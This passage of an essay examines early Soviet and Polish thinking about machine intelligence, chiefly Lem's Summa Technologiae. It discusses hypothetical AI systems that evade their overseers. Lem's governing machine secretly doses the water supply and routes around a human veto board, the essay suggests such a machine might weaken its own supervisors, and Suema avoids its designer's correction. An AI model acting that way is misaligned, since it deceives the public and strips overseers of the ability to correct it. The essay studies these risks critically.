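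A rule against cutting people open would have stopped that attack. But a machine whose only goal is the research would look for another way to get the data, and the designer would have to forbid each harmful method before Suema thought of it. He has already underestimated Suema several times. Brakes that stopped the machine whenever a person objected would be more useful, but they would give Suema a reason to avoid waking the designer. He may also be an unreliable judge of these matters. He retired after a brain injury that affected his memory, the conductor calls him a crackpot, and Suema could be right about his illness.

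### Kolmogorov and Shklovsky

Dneprov published both stories three years after Sobolev, Kitov and Lyapunov defended cybernetics in print. *Soviet Cybernetics* (Flores, 2022) presents their article as the first positive account of cybernetics in the Soviet scientific press. Much of "Suema" is a popular lecture on the subject, in which the designer explains binary code, programs and the electrical signals in a frog's optic nerve. The references to Pavlov also helped make thinking machines respectable, because his physiology had been official doctrine since 1950.

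On 6 April 1961 Andrei Kolmogorov, a leading Soviet mathematician, gave a lecture at Moscow State University called "Automata and Life". He asked whether machines could reproduce, whether their descendants could improve on them, and whether machines could want things and set themselves tasks that their designers had not. *K diskusi o perspektivách kybernetiky* (Tondl, 1963), a Czech survey of the debate, quotes him as one of the "extremely daring" cyberneticists who saw no limit in principle to analysing life, including human consciousness, in cybernetic terms.

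One objection was that some mathematical problems have no general method for solving them, so no machine can solve them. Kolmogorov replied that people can't solve them either. To claim that humans have an advantage here, one would have to imagine a person as an infinitely complex organism with an infinite store of truths.

The engineers Artobolevsky and Kobrinsky accepted that automata would solve more and more problems but denied that machines would think as people do. They expected the difference to grow as people learned more about themselves. Tondl supports this by noting that early aeroplanes resembled birds more closely than later ones. The engineers saw the difference between human and machine thinking as a limit on machines, but it gives little reassurance about safety, because a capable mind that works quite differently from a human one is harder to predict.

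Tondl also argues that people's abilities cannot be separated from those of their tools, so every advance in machines is an advance in human powers. This may explain why the debate he describes was about whether machines could think, and hardly about whether people could stop them. His argument is reasonable for a steam hammer, but it assumes that people stay in charge of the tool. That assumption fails for Suema, whose strong arms give no power to the designer lying on the floor.

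The astrophysicist Iosif Shklovsky drew on Kolmogorov to discuss artificial intelligent beings in *Universe, Life, Intelligence* (1962), which he later expanded in English with Carl Sagan. He suggested that such beings might live far longer than people and so be better suited to travel between the stars, and that very old civilisations might consist of them. Shklovsky treated this as a possible stage in the development of life, whereas a reader of Bostrom would first want to know what had happened to the beings' builders.

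### What could appear in print

According to Christopher in *Stalin's "Loss of Sensation"*, censorship under Stalin nearly ended the early Soviet tradition of science fiction film. In *Loss of Sensation*, released in 1935, a peaceful reformer dies and an armed uprising succeeds.

Conditions were easier by 1961, though even Kolmogorov took precautions. He wrote to Aksel Berg, the admiral who headed the Academy's council on cybernetics, about a popular version of his ideas. He said that the ideas were not new and that many colleagues shared them, but that if Keldysh, the Academy's president, found publication quite inadmissible for some reason, the magazine would listen to him.

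Isaac Asimov, who introduced the English anthology, had expected Soviet authors to have trouble with stories about society, most of all with warnings that begin "if this goes on". He found that they could instead write that if this goes on, society will become ideal. He also noticed that "Siema" uses the old plot of the creature that attacks its maker, but the designer only has to improve the design, without the usual moral that some things are best left alone.

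The endings also vary with the setting. Ripple's robots belong to a country that uses dollars, Cookling works for an Admiralty, and both stories end with dead inventors. Suema's designer is a Soviet war veteran on the railway line to Sochi, and his accident ends with a promising idea for a repair. Three works are too few to prove a rule, and Asimov suspected that the stories available in English had been carefully selected. But an author writing about a disastrous weapons programme had an obvious reason to set it abroad, and it was dangerous to ask in a story who would hold Hamilton's transmitter in a socialist country.

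## Summa Technologiae on who steers technology

The Soviet stories are mostly about who owns the machines, while in *Summa Technologiae* (1964) Lem asked whether anybody controls technology at all. The title plays on the *Summa Theologiae* of the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, and Lem's book is nearly as wide in scope. Its eight chapters cover forecasting, evolution, civilisations on other planets, thinking machines, the limits of engineering, artificial experience, automated science and the redesign of the human body.

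Lem knew cybernetics from Wiener's 1948 book, which he had read with a dictionary while teaching himself English. Majewski (2018), in *Between an Animal and a Machine*, reads *Summa* as a utopian plan for the human species to take over its own evolution. But Brown (2026), in *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop*, quotes Lem's admission in 1991 that "even the overall structure eluded me at the time".

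### Forecasting without dates

Lem spends much of the first chapter explaining why forecasts fail. In a 1948 forecast of nuclear weapons up to 1960, the physicist Patrick Blackett assumed that they would stay in the kiloton range because no target would be worth a megaton. Around 1955 people expected fusion power soon. Forecasters also extend present trends in straight lines, which is why nineteenth-century artists drew future skies full of balloons.

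People also expect history to end the way a novel does. Suppose someone in the 1930s had learned that by 1960 two hostile camps would each be able to annihilate the other. Lem thinks this person would have predicted either annihilation or total disarmament, but neither had happened. He compares the world to a sick man who expects either to recover soon or to die quickly, and doesn't consider that he might go on moaning into old age.

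This is a fair warning to anyone who treats paradise and extinction as the only possible results of AI. It is weaker as reassurance, because people can look back on a nuclear stand-off only if it has held. Lem says only that he hopes human history will have no final end.

Lem's own method is to describe what might be possible given what people already know, however improbable. He can suggest that machines will one day do science without saying when, or what the machines will look like. This avoids Blackett's mistake but makes Lem hard to refute, because he gives no dates or probabilities to check.

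### Two evolutions

Living things can keep their condition steady while their surroundings change, an ability called homeostasis. Legs, shells and warm blood all help with this, and Lem regards technology as an artificial extension of the same ability. He calls the development of technology "technoevolution" and compares it in detail with biological evolution.

In both technology and biology, new forms start as modified old ones. The first car was a coach without its shaft, much as the first birds were lizards with feathers. Designs vary, and those that do best in their surroundings push out the others. The car displaced the stagecoach and then branched into the bus, the tank and the fire engine. Makers copy the designs that survive, so successful features pass from one model to the next, along with some useless ones. Lem compares the chrome trim that attracts car buyers to the plumage that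 attracts peahens.

Some of Lem's parallels between technology and biological evolution are loose. He observes that new designs, like new species, tend to start small, and that giants such as the last airships appear shortly before a decline. But early computers filled a room, and computers are still widely used now that they fit in a pocket.

Lem says it is usually impossible to tell how much of a product's shape comes from what designers offer and how much from what buyers want, because each keeps influencing the other. When Boudry and Friederich compare AI developers with cattle breeders, they assume that somebody decides which traits to keep, but nobody does in Lem's account of designers and buyers.

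Lem says the parallel between biological and technical evolution fails because nature causes the first, whereas people, at least for now, cause the second. Technology is therefore not amoral, as biological evolution is. In a later passage that Konior quotes, he argues that whoever understands the consequences of a decision and has the power to make it also bears the responsibility. Evolution isn't responsible for the vast numbers of creatures it killed by trial and error, but a scientist can't escape responsibility by saying that he only gathers information.

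Lem's readers disagree about how important human responsibility is in *Summa Technologiae*. Konior (2023) holds that Lem dismisses human-centred ethics as irrelevant. Majewski thinks a remark about responsibility in the endnotes is unconnected to the rest of the book. Zylinska (2013), Lem's English translator, disagrees. In *Evolution is not all that*, she argues that people have a unique responsibility even though evolution produced them without a plan and other forms will probably replace them. Her reading seems better, because Lem complains that civilisation has no rudder, which he would have no reason to do if he thought of people as one more blind cause.

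### Who controls whom?

Lem asks whether technology causes us or we cause it. His answer, roughly, is that people make every technology but do not choose where technology as a whole is going. No single Stone Age genius invented farming and persuaded others to adopt it. The change took many generations, and each took the way of life it was born into for granted.

Modern inventors act more deliberately, but their work still has results they did not intend. Alchemists looking for the philosopher's stone found porcelain. None of the discoverers of atomic energy was trying to make it possible to destroy life on Earth. A civilisation therefore contains both what its members wanted and much that nobody planned. Lem adds that growing knowledge makes surprises rarer but potentially much worse, because a physicist's work can have unforeseen consequences for everyone, whereas an alchemist might burn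 down his workshop.

Technology also changes the people who have to judge it. Lem asks what the old can teach children who no longer live as their parents did. In another passage that Konior quotes, he says that no morality stands outside history. The ethics of the Sumerians 5,000 years ago were somewhat like ours, but those of much earlier people would terrify us.

If this is right, later approval is poor evidence that a change was good. Suppose machines take over most public decisions, and a century later nobody minds. People may be content because the arrangement works well, or because nobody alive has ever taken part in a public decision.

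This complicates Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which refers to *desirable* future development, because a population that has changed enough might call its own diminished state desirable. Extinction is a clearer case because nobody would be left to approve of it. People today can still judge by their own standards, since they have no others, while admitting that their descendants may not share them.

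### The charge of determinism

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and determines how society changes, whatever people choose. Some of Lem's sentences sound determinist, such as one Konior quotes in which civilisation functions not "as it wishes, but as it must".

A process that nobody directs need not have a fixed course. Lem compares civilisation to a well-built ship without a rudder. Wind and current carry it, and nobody on board can say which port it will reach. He wants people to fit a rudder, which a strict determinist would consider pointless.

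Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace the history of stronger claims. The American historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal production and predicted that by 2025 technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity". Vinge wrote in 1983 that the singularity was more certain than how it would come about. The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that each technology levels off, but argues that one with steeper growth always succeeds it, so overall progress stays exponential. He extends the pattern back to the Big Bang and calls the singularity our destiny. Bostrom says only that a radical transformation is likely if present trends continue and superintelligence proves feasible.

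Lem agrees with all of them that machines could think, but he sets no date and expects exponential growth to break down. His position is closer to Bostrom's than to Kurzweil's. The rapid progress of AI since Fisher and Severini wrote does not prove the stronger claim either, because something can happen without having been inevitable.

Fisher and Severini also warn that belief in a coming transformation makes competitors hurry to achieve it first. A government that thinks someone will build the machine anyway has little reason to hold back, like a state that expects its rival to go on arming Newts.

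A stronger objection to Lem is that *Summa* hardly mentions politics or social life, which makes technology look more independent than it is. Parliaments, companies and armies decide which research to pay for, but they rarely appear in his account of civilisation. Majewski, who notes the omission, suggests that Lem would have had trouble with the censors and probably also thought that social change, unlike technology, follows no laws a forecaster could use.

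### Too much to know

Lem expected technological growth to break down because people would not be able to handle their discoveries. The science writer Lee Billings explains the argument in Nautilus. At first technology makes a society more stable by protecting it from famine and disease, and a stable society can develop more technology. But discoveries pile up until human brains can no longer interpret them or act on them efficiently. At this "information barrier" exponential growth ends, and society enters a crisis from which it may never fully recover.

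Training more scientists helps only for a while, since there can't be more scientists than people. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a country of 40 million has 1 million researchers who can each deal with four new questions a year. One million new questions arise in the first year, and that number doubles every ten years, while the number of researchers doubles every twenty.

| Year | New questions (millions) | Researchers (millions) | Questions per researcher | Share they can deal with |
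|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 40 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 60 | 64 | 8 | 8 | 50% |
| 80 | 256 | 16 | 16 | 25% |
| 100 | 1,024 | 32 | 32 | 12.5% |

Nobody notices a problem for forty years. If better tools doubled what each researcher could do, they would delay the shortage by only twenty years. If the number of researchers also doubled every ten years, it would exceed the whole population after about 53 years.

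A civilisation in this position must either choose which questions to pursue or find something other than people to pursue them. Choosing is hard because nobody knows the value of an unexplored field. Lem feared that success in one area would absorb so much effort that people would miss better opportunities elsewhere.

The weak point in the argument is that a good theory replaces many separate results, so knowledge doesn't only pile up. Anyone who knows Newton's laws can calculate planetary positions that earlier astronomers had to look up in tables. Such theories could delay the crisis for a long time, but only while people keep finding them.

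The crisis would count as existential in Bostrom's sense if the standstill were permanent and deprived humanity of most of its potential. It also gives people a reason other than greed or rivalry to build thinking machines, so even a world without competing states would face pressure to build them. Good expected such machines to set off an explosion of progress, whereas Lem thought people would need them to prevent a slowdown.

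Billings describes the result as a paradox in which people must hand over their agency to stay in control of their fate. But this follows only if slower science means losing control. A society could decide to learn less each year and live with the tools it has. It might then be unable to deal with their side effects, such as the radioactive waste that already worried Lem. Slowing down would still be a choice, though one that Billings thinks Lem could hardly bear to consider.

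### Growing theories

Lem's solution is to automate science, and his boldest proposal is information farming. A fertilised egg is much simpler than an adult, yet it develops into one by following instructions. Lem imagines an artificial system that similarly starts with scientific information and rules for development. People would cross pieces of information and let them grow into a mature theory.

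Lem's model is the genetic code, which he contrasts with human language because it "constructs philosophers, while ours constructs only philosophies". The code has produced bats that navigate by echo, though it contains no knowledge of acoustics. Nobody has to check whether its instructions are true, because animals with bad ones die.

Brown credits Lem with anticipating deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks on data, because Lem expected people to evolve intelligent machines rather than design them. The general idea has held up well, but it was not Lem's alone, since he cites the perceptron, an early neural network that could already learn to recognise letters. Training a network by correcting its errors is also a more directed process than natural selection.

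Majewski objects that a farmed theory is still a theory, so someone has to decipher it before anyone can build anything with it. Selection is also harder for theories than for animals. An animal with bad instructions dies without anyone having to test it, but someone has to test a theory to find out that it is bad, and experiments take time and laboratories. Information farming would therefore work best where theories can be tested quickly and with little equipment.

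### The gnostic machine

Lem also describes a "gnostic machine", which would take account of far more variables than any human theorist could and produce a theory as a huge system of equations. He wonders whether people could use those equations. Just as a swimmer needs a ship to cross an ocean, someone who sets the machine a problem might depend on it at every stage. The machine might also show him problems he had never suspected, and Lem asks who would then be in charge. Konior thinks deep learning systems like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins without giving an explanation that people can follow, are already such machines.

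Mathematics now offers a more extreme case. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, in the newsletter Understanding AI, November 2026). He had found it with the company's AI, Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct on 21 November, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*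 (November 2026).

People can rely on the proof without reading it, as long as they trust the much smaller program that checks the steps and make sure that the final statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. The result is also very useful, because many theorems that mathematicians had already proved by assuming the hypothesis no longer depend on an assumption.

Such a proof can also be shortened. By 25 November there was a version of 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed it by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

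The proof shows that people can control what they accept even when they can't follow the reasoning. They could do so here because they had asked the question themselves, 167 years earlier, and a computer could check the answer completely. A gnostic machine would often lack these two conditions. A theory about the climate or the human body has no complete check. It can pass every test people think of and still fail in untested conditions, and people who can't follow the theory will have trouble guessing which conditions those are.

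Automated discovery could also make the information crisis worse in one respect. If machines answer a thousand times as many questions, people still have to decide which answers to act on.

### Kołakowski's review

The philosopher Leszek Kołakowski reviewed *Summa* in November 1964 in *Twórczość*, then Poland's leading literary journal. He admired the book's intellectual qualities but complained that Lem had mixed facts and fantasies so thoroughly that nobody could tell them apart. He wrote that people in Poland dreamed of razor blades that shaved, while Lem's visions sounded as practical as a new bridge over the Vistula and certainly more practical than new water filters for Warsaw. Majewski gives a full account of the quarrel that followed.

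His main charge was that Lem was a brilliant ideologist of technocracy, convinced that every real human problem has a technological solution. He also thought Lem reduced people's metaphysical needs to physiology and cybernetics. In his own view, modern science had left philosophy with everything it had before.

In a discussion of the book in a philosophical journal, Lem replied that he was no more an ideologist than a man in a dinghy on the open sea who believes in using his oars. He had written that the only way to deal with technology is with another technology because he thought it was true, though he was not particularly enthusiastic about it. His reply answers the accusation of enthusiasm well, but it is less convincing on whether technology is enough, since the man in the dinghy still has to decide where to row.

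Lem recognized this problem. Late in *Summa* he describes rich societies in which people have swimming pools and television but nothing to aim or hope for, and he says that a beggar who believed in heaven was better off. Kołakowski could have written much of that passage. But Lem then proposes to engineer a world inside a machine, with intelligent inhabitants and a real afterlife programmed into it. Its builders might eventually decide to move in. Kołakowski's description of Lem seems fairly accurate, since Lem proposes a machine even as the remedy for the loss of religious faith.

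In 1991 Lem returned to the dispute in the essay "Thirty Years Later", about half of it extracts from *Summa*. Virtual reality had just become fashionable, and Lem argued that it fulfilled his idea of phantomatics, artificial experience that people cannot tell from the real thing. Kołakowski had dismissed that idea as a fairy tale. Lem also brought up Kołakowski's early enthusiasm for communism. Kołakowski answered that Lem felt hurt because humanity did not admire him enough.

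A writer in Electronic Book Review finds Lem's claim to have anticipated virtual reality quite convincing. Lem later admitted that he had got carried away by press reports. He compared phantomatics to a new Mercedes and the virtual reality of the time to a steam-driven three-wheeler of 1769.

This was an odd defence, because Lem was asking readers to judge him by a particular invention after beginning *Summa* by explaining why nobody should judge the future that way. Virtual reality also had little bearing on Kołakowski's main charge, since foreseeing it is evidence that Lem was good at imagining machines, not that machines can solve every human problem.

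## Summa Technologiae on thinking machines that govern

Kołakowski's charge of technocracy fits badly with the fourth chapter of *Summa Technologiae*, where Lem argues that a machine could in principle regulate a whole society but that people should not let it. The chapter is about intellectronics, his name for the engineering of artificial intelligence. It moves from machines that help scientists to machines that manage steel mills, and then to one that manages an economy. Much of its political argument goes back to *Dialogues* (or *Dialogs*, 1957), where Lem had already asked why governments regulate badly.

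### Late reports

*Dialogues* is a series of conversations between Hylas, an enthusiast, and Philonous, who usually corrects him. Lem took both names from the eighteenth-century philosopher George Berkeley. In the seventh and longest conversation, which Majewski summarises, Philonous applies feedback theory to capitalism and socialism.

A system with feedback measures the results of its actions and adjusts, as a thermostat does. If the measurements arrive late, the system keeps correcting an error that no longer exists. Suppose demand for shoes rises from 100 to 110 pairs a month, and each month the planners change output by the whole shortage or surplus in their latest report.

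| Month | Output if reports are up to date | Output if reports are one month late | Output if reports are two months late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 110 | 110 | 100 |
| 4 | 110 | 120 | 120 |
| 6 | 110 | 100 | 130 |
| 8 | 110 | 110 | 100 |
| 10 | 110 | 120 | 70 |
| 12 | 110 | 100 | 110 |
| 14 | 110 | 110 | 180 |

The planners follow the same sensible rule in all three cases. With up-to-date reports, they solve the problem at once. With a one-month delay, output swings between 100 and 120 forever, and with a two-month delay, each swing is larger than the last.

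Philonous thinks capitalism has booms and slumps largely because supply reacts late to changes in demand. In a centrally planned economy, sending reports to the centre and orders back also causes delay. Decisions are also passed upwards until the people at the top have more than they can handle. The leaders then enlarge the central administration, which lengthens the delay because each report has to pass through more levels. Philonous compares the result to an animal that has to control its heartbeat, blood pressure and breathing consciously, and can do nothing else.

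Unlike an animal population, which lasts only if it keeps its own balance, an unstable society can last a long time if its rulers hold it together by force. In the final dialogue, Philonous adds that repression and prohibition simplify a society by leaving people fewer choices, which makes their behavior easier to predict.

Lem gave no real examples in 1957, but in an essay for a later edition he analysed the planned economy of communist Poland. When a plan is physically impossible, managers who should be partners start competing for supplies, and personal connections decide which parts of the plan they fulfil. Since this competition is illegal, central planners can't see it, and they lose track of the economy they are meant to direct.

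Majewski rejects the common view that the whole book is camouflage for an attack on socialism. Philonous also criticises capitalism, and he hopes science will eventually design a better society than either system. Lem later said the book had put too much hope in cybernetics. But if the planners fail because they are slow and overloaded, a fast machine that can handle enormous amounts of information looks like the obvious replacement.

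### A machine cleverer than its builder

Lem asks whether a machine could multiply intelligence as much as a crane multiplies its operator's strength, and reckons that such an amplifier would have an IQ of 10,000. The figure means little, since IQ scores only compare people with one another, but he uses it to introduce a real difficulty. If a programmer writes down in advance everything the machine will do, the program also limits the machine's intelligence, so it seems impossible to build something cleverer than oneself.

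W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, had proposed a way round this in "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier" (1956). He treated solving a problem as selecting the right answer from many possible ones. One part of the machine generates possibilities, at random if necessary, and another rejects those that fail a test.

Suppose an engineer needs an alloy with certain properties but doesn't know what to put in it, and only one mixture in a million will work. Trying ten mixtures a day, the engineer would need about 270 years on average. A machine that made and tested 100,000 a day would need about ten days. The engineer has to know how to recognise a good alloy but not how to find one, so the machine can find an alloy that its builder could not.

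Lem thinks Ashby's machine would help someone choose between known paths, but not someone who first has to guess that a path exists. His example seems to be the step to quantum physics. A machine could in principle find the right equation by generating every possible one and checking them against measurements, but there are so many that random generation would almost never reach a good one. A machine that did a scientist's creative work would therefore need a way to guess where to look, and Lem imagined his gnostic machine for this purpose.

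### Results without explanations

Lem's answer to the difficulty is that people may not need to design the machine's thinking. They could treat the machine as a "black box", a device that turns inputs into the right outputs by means nobody knows.

His strangest example is an aquarium of ciliates, which are single-celled animals. Experimenters fed them powdered iron, then altered how they swam by changing the magnetic field around the tank. The field was the input and the swimming was the output. Nobody had found a use for this device, but its builders had made a working system out of parts they could not have designed and hardly understood. Lem also describes a man jumping over a ditch, whose brain does all the necessary calculation even though he could not write down any of the equations.

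Lem points out that people once understood their own tools. No one now understands every machine in use, but somebody understands each of them, so society as a whole still has the knowledge. A black box would be the first kind of machine that nobody understood.

Lem gives two different reasons why people will not know how the box works. At first he says it is mainly because they won't need to. A few pages later, when the box is running a country, he says that nobody *can* know. If an explanation is only difficult to produce, a government could insist on having one before it put a box in charge of anything important, but if none is possible, it can only watch how the box behaves. Lem assumes that no explanation is possible but doesn't show that this must be so, although a government in a hurry might well skip the explanation even if it could get one.

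Brown compares the black box to modern neural networks. The comparison works well, since training can produce a capable system whose makers can't explain its answers. But a network is less mysterious than a tank of ciliates, because engineers can read every number inside it. They still have difficulty understanding what billions of those numbers do together.

### The morality of a steel mill

Lem takes his first example of a machine in charge from Stafford Beer, a British pioneer of management cybernetics whom he mistakes for an American. Beer wanted to give a large steel mill a "brain" that would respond to every disturbance in supplies, labour or demand by reorganising the mill until it was stable again. This would make the mill a homeostat, a system that keeps chosen variables within limits, as a living organism does.

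Beer's critics complained that the mill had no religion, and Lem thinks they had noticed something important. An organism's only standard of value is its own survival, and it will destroy other organisms to survive. Lem asks whether the mill may likewise destroy its competitors, and whether it should maximise production or profit. He also wonders whether the mill should turn itself into a plastics factory to survive if the world stops needing steel.

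Beer answered that a board of owners would make all such decisions and the brain would only carry them out. Lem replies that the brain would still make moral decisions, for example when it cut wages or dismissed workers to keep the mill running efficiently.

He then imagines several mills, each with its own brain. If a brain has to ask a human manager before ruining a competitor, the mill no longer regulates itself. If it doesn't have to ask, one mill may bankrupt all the others by doing its job too well, and the national economy may collapse. Programming labour law into every brain would protect the workers, but the brains might then do more harm to competitors or to steelmakers abroad. A brain that took everyone's interests into account would also produce less efficiently than one that ignored them.

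Konior writes that *Summa* aims for a detached view of technology rather than an ethical one. This describes much of the book, but in these pages Lem asks who gets hurt and does not let Beer leave that question to the board.

One way to stop the mills from harming people and each other is to put a more powerful machine above them. It would impose labour law and fair dealing on all the brains and try to end unemployment. Lem calls government by such machines electrocracy. In his account, people appoint a machine ruler to control the machines they already have, not because they worship technology.

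### A contraceptive in the drinking water

The ruling machine learns from its mistakes, so it may put the country through several terrible crises before it regulates well. Lem supposes that it has achieved a stable economy and a high standard of living. Its forecasting section then predicts that living standards will start to fall, either next year or in thirty years, because the population is growing faster than the means of supporting it.

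The machine also receives information about a new chemical. The chemical is harmless to health, but a woman who takes it regularly can conceive on only a few days a year instead of more than a hundred. The machine decides to add tiny doses of it to the whole country's drinking water.

The plan works only if it stays secret, because people who knew about it would drink from rivers and wells. The machine must therefore either tell the public and face opposition, or say nothing and preserve the balance for the common good. Lem calls such secret rule cryptocracy. Konior explains the word as giving machines too much responsibility, which is slightly too broad, because people could give a machine great responsibility and still insist that it publish everything it did.

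Lem then adds that safeguard. The machine has to announce every change it plans, and a human advisory board can veto it. The board forbids the chemical. But the machine still has the same target, so after a few vetoes it looks for other ways to reach it. It might encourage people to marry later, or make small families financially attractive. If those measures aren't enough, it will try less direct ones.

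Lem imagines a medicine that prevents tooth decay but also causes a genetic mutation. The mutation affects fertility only in combination with another, which is caused by a medicine that many men already take against baldness. The machine has no information about genes. It detects only that births fall where people use the tooth medicine, and it reports this to the board. The board's scientists test the tooth medicine on animals and find no effect on fertility, because the animals aren't also given the baldness medicine. The machine is then free to promote the tooth medicine in every way it can. The two mutations spread through the population until they often occur together, and the birth rate falls.

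As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose that a couple has fewer children only if one partner carries the tooth mutation and the other carries the baldness mutation. About 2 per cent of couples are affected if a tenth of the population carries each mutation, and about 44 per cent if half the population does. The number of affected couples rises more than twentyfold when the number of carriers rises fivefold, so even an early trial on human couples might have found very little.

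Lem admits that the story is crude but cites thalidomide, a drug that had recently caused severe birth defects, as evidence that it is not far-fetched. After a century of such government, he adds, every sixth child might have a short tail. People might also be less intelligent on average, because clever people make the machine's work harder. Philonous had said something similar about repression, but this machine would simplify society without threatening anyone.

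### The argument in steps

1. A modern society is so complex that only a very complex regulator can cope with it.
2. A machine that learns from its results could eventually do this better than people.
3. Its builders can give it a target, such as a high and stable standard of living, but cannot list in advance everything that people would refuse to sacrifice for it.
4. Some measures that people would reject help to reach the target.
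5. If people would defeat a measure once they knew about it, the machine does better by concealing it. If neither the machine nor anyone else understands what a measure does, there is nothing to disclose.
6. A human board can stop only what it recognises as harmful.
7. So the machine will sooner or later govern by methods that people do not know about and would not accept.

Lem concludes that people should not build this machine, and he calls his argument a *reductio ad absurdum* of the idea. He does not predict that they will build it.

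The first premise is weaker than it looks. In *Dialogues* Lem had shown mainly that a *central* regulator becomes overloaded, and contrasted central planning with the short connections between supply and demand in a market. A society that regulates itself through many local decisions may not need one huge brain, human or electronic. But in *Summa* machines like the steel mills make the local decisions, and the central machine is there to restrain those machines.

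The story of the tooth medicine supports the conclusion better than the story of the drinking water does. Requiring the machine to publish its plans would be enough to keep it from adding the chemical to the water, but in the medicine story the machine reports all the information it has and the harm still happens. The medicine story depends on the machine finding correlations without understanding causes. A machine that understood genetics could have warned the board, but it would probably also be better at predicting which plans the public would oppose, and at hiding them. More capable regulators might therefore deceive the public more often, even if they cause fewer accidents.

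Lem also makes an argument that doesn't depend on secrecy. He imagines a society that scientists have designed from the beginning, with a regulator whose goals match those of its people. If the people later decided, for example, to explore space instead of redesigning their own bodies, the regulator would still be protecting the old equilibrium. Lem concludes that a society can't hand over the burden of deciding its own fate.

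Lem's examples all come from capitalist economies, which was probably the safer choice in Poland in 1964. But this last argument applies at least as well to a socialist state that claims to plan scientifically.

### No electronic Satan

Lem rules out a revolt of thinking machines against people. He regards the idea as a medieval superstition restated in technical terms, and promises that "no Intelligence Amplifier will turn into an Electronic Antichrist". People who expect a revolt imagine the machine as an artificial human being, and he sees no reason why anyone would build one. If very complex machines did develop personalities, these would be quite unlike ours. He does expect dangers, but ones that nobody can yet imagine.

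This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that machines will hate their makers or long for freedom, but it doesn't answer Bostrom, whose machine resists correction only because correction would stop it from reaching its goal. Lem's regulator could do much the same thing by its usual method. If vetoes disturb the economy, it may detect that the country is more stable when the board is divided, short of staff or badly informed. It would then favour measures that produce such boards, without knowing that it was weakening its own supervisors. Lem doesn't draw this conclusion, but it follows from his description of the machine.

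Lem also reassures his readers that nobody intends to replace people throughout civilisation, only in particular jobs. This is surprising, because he says elsewhere in *Summa* that civilisation contains much that nobody intended. He is more cautious in a later essay, "Small Robots", where he allows that machines with a will of their own might one day begin to resist us, though he still dismisses the robot rebellions of popular fiction.

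### Bostrom, Wiener and Lem

| | Standard takeover argument | Wiener's 1960 warning | Lem's regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the machine can do | Outthink people at almost everything | Act faster than people can follow | Regulate better than people, perhaps without understanding causes |
| What is wrong with its goal | Its builders failed to give it the goal they intended | Its owners left out part of what they wanted | It covers living standards and stability but not most other things people value |
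| What the machine does | Gains power and keeps it | Carries out its instructions | Tries anything that goes together with stability |
| Why people can't correct it | It resists them | They learn too late what it is doing | They don't know what to object to |

Lem's argument assumes much less about the machine than the standard one does. It doesn't require an intelligence explosion, and the machine doesn't have to seize power because people give it power at the start. The argument holds even if they keep the right to interfere. But it does make a political assumption, that people will put one machine in charge of the whole economy.

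Lem is much closer to Wiener, and says so. He refers to a chapter on the unpredictable results of such regulators, which Wiener added to a new edition of *Cybernetics*. Both men worry that a machine will do exactly what its owners asked and that the owners will regret it. Both think the basic problem is a failure of feedback.

Wiener's machine acts so fast that the damage is complete before people understand it, a problem that a slower machine would solve. Slowing the machine would make no difference to Lem's problem, because his machine can act so slowly that the damage may take a century to appear, by which time almost everyone alive has grown up with it.

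It would also be harder to notice that Lem's machine had gone wrong. The owner of Wiener's bottle factory eventually goes bankrupt, but in Lem's country living standards stay high, unemployment stays low and the population stops growing, so every figure the machine's builders thought of measuring would show success.

### Would people hand over everything?

A country could keep several regulators instead of one supreme regulator. Lem's steel mill example starts this way, and he thinks the arrangement is unstable because the most ruthless regulator wins. But he passes over ordinary remedies. Governments have broken up monopolies before, and they could break up one with an electronic manager.

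Several regulators would also make hidden effects easier to discover. If only one of ten regions promoted the tooth medicine, its falling birth rate would stand out against the other nine. Under a single national regulator, there would be no other regions to compare. This advantage would disappear if the regulators all learned from the same data and adopted the same measures. Regions with more cautious regulators might grow more slowly and come under pressure to copy their neighbours, as Kulveit and colleagues expect of countries that hold back on AI.

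Lem considers a human veto more carefully. He has three doubts about it:

- In most cases the board won't know whether to use it.
- If the board uses it too often, the machine will no longer be regulating anything, and society may fall into chaos.
- It isn't clear whose interests the board will represent. Lem compares the machine to President Kennedy, whose plans for health care had met with a veto of this kind. In that comparison the machine is right and the board is wrong.

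A rough calculation shows why the first two doubts are connected. Suppose the machine proposes 1,000 measures a year, of which ten are seriously harmful. The board catches nine of the ten, but also blocks a tenth of the harmless measures. It then issues 108 vetoes a year, of which 99 are unnecessary. The government would soon be under pressure to make the board less strict. Even if it didn't give in, one harmful measure would get through every year.

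The board could do better by deciding in stages. It could allow a new measure in only one region for twenty years, or let every measure expire unless the board renewed it. It would probably have caught the tooth medicine this way. But it would lose much of the speed that made the machine attractive, and a country that expected to be poorer next year might not be willing to wait.

Lem would let machines handle particular economic and administrative tasks and run simulations of society for scientists to study. He wants people to use black boxes as "an experimental training ground" while still making both the plan and the final decision themselves. This compromise is sensible, but it doesn't remove the difficulty.

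Later in the same chapter, Lem rejects the hope that people will always be able to follow what a cleverer machine is doing, as pupils can follow a teacher's geometry. If he is right, the people who make the final decision will often have to accept or refuse advice they can't assess. They can judge an adviser by its past results, but people judged the regulator that way too, and its results looked excellent.

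People could also lose power while still formally making every decision. Krzanowski and Polak (2021), in *The Future of AI*, turn to *The Cyberiad*, Lem's stories about robots, for the questions that people forget to ask before they let AI systems control their lives. One such question under electrocracy is whether people could take back control. A ministry that has followed a machine's advice for forty years may still have the right to ignore it, but the officials who knew how to run the economy without the machine will have retired.

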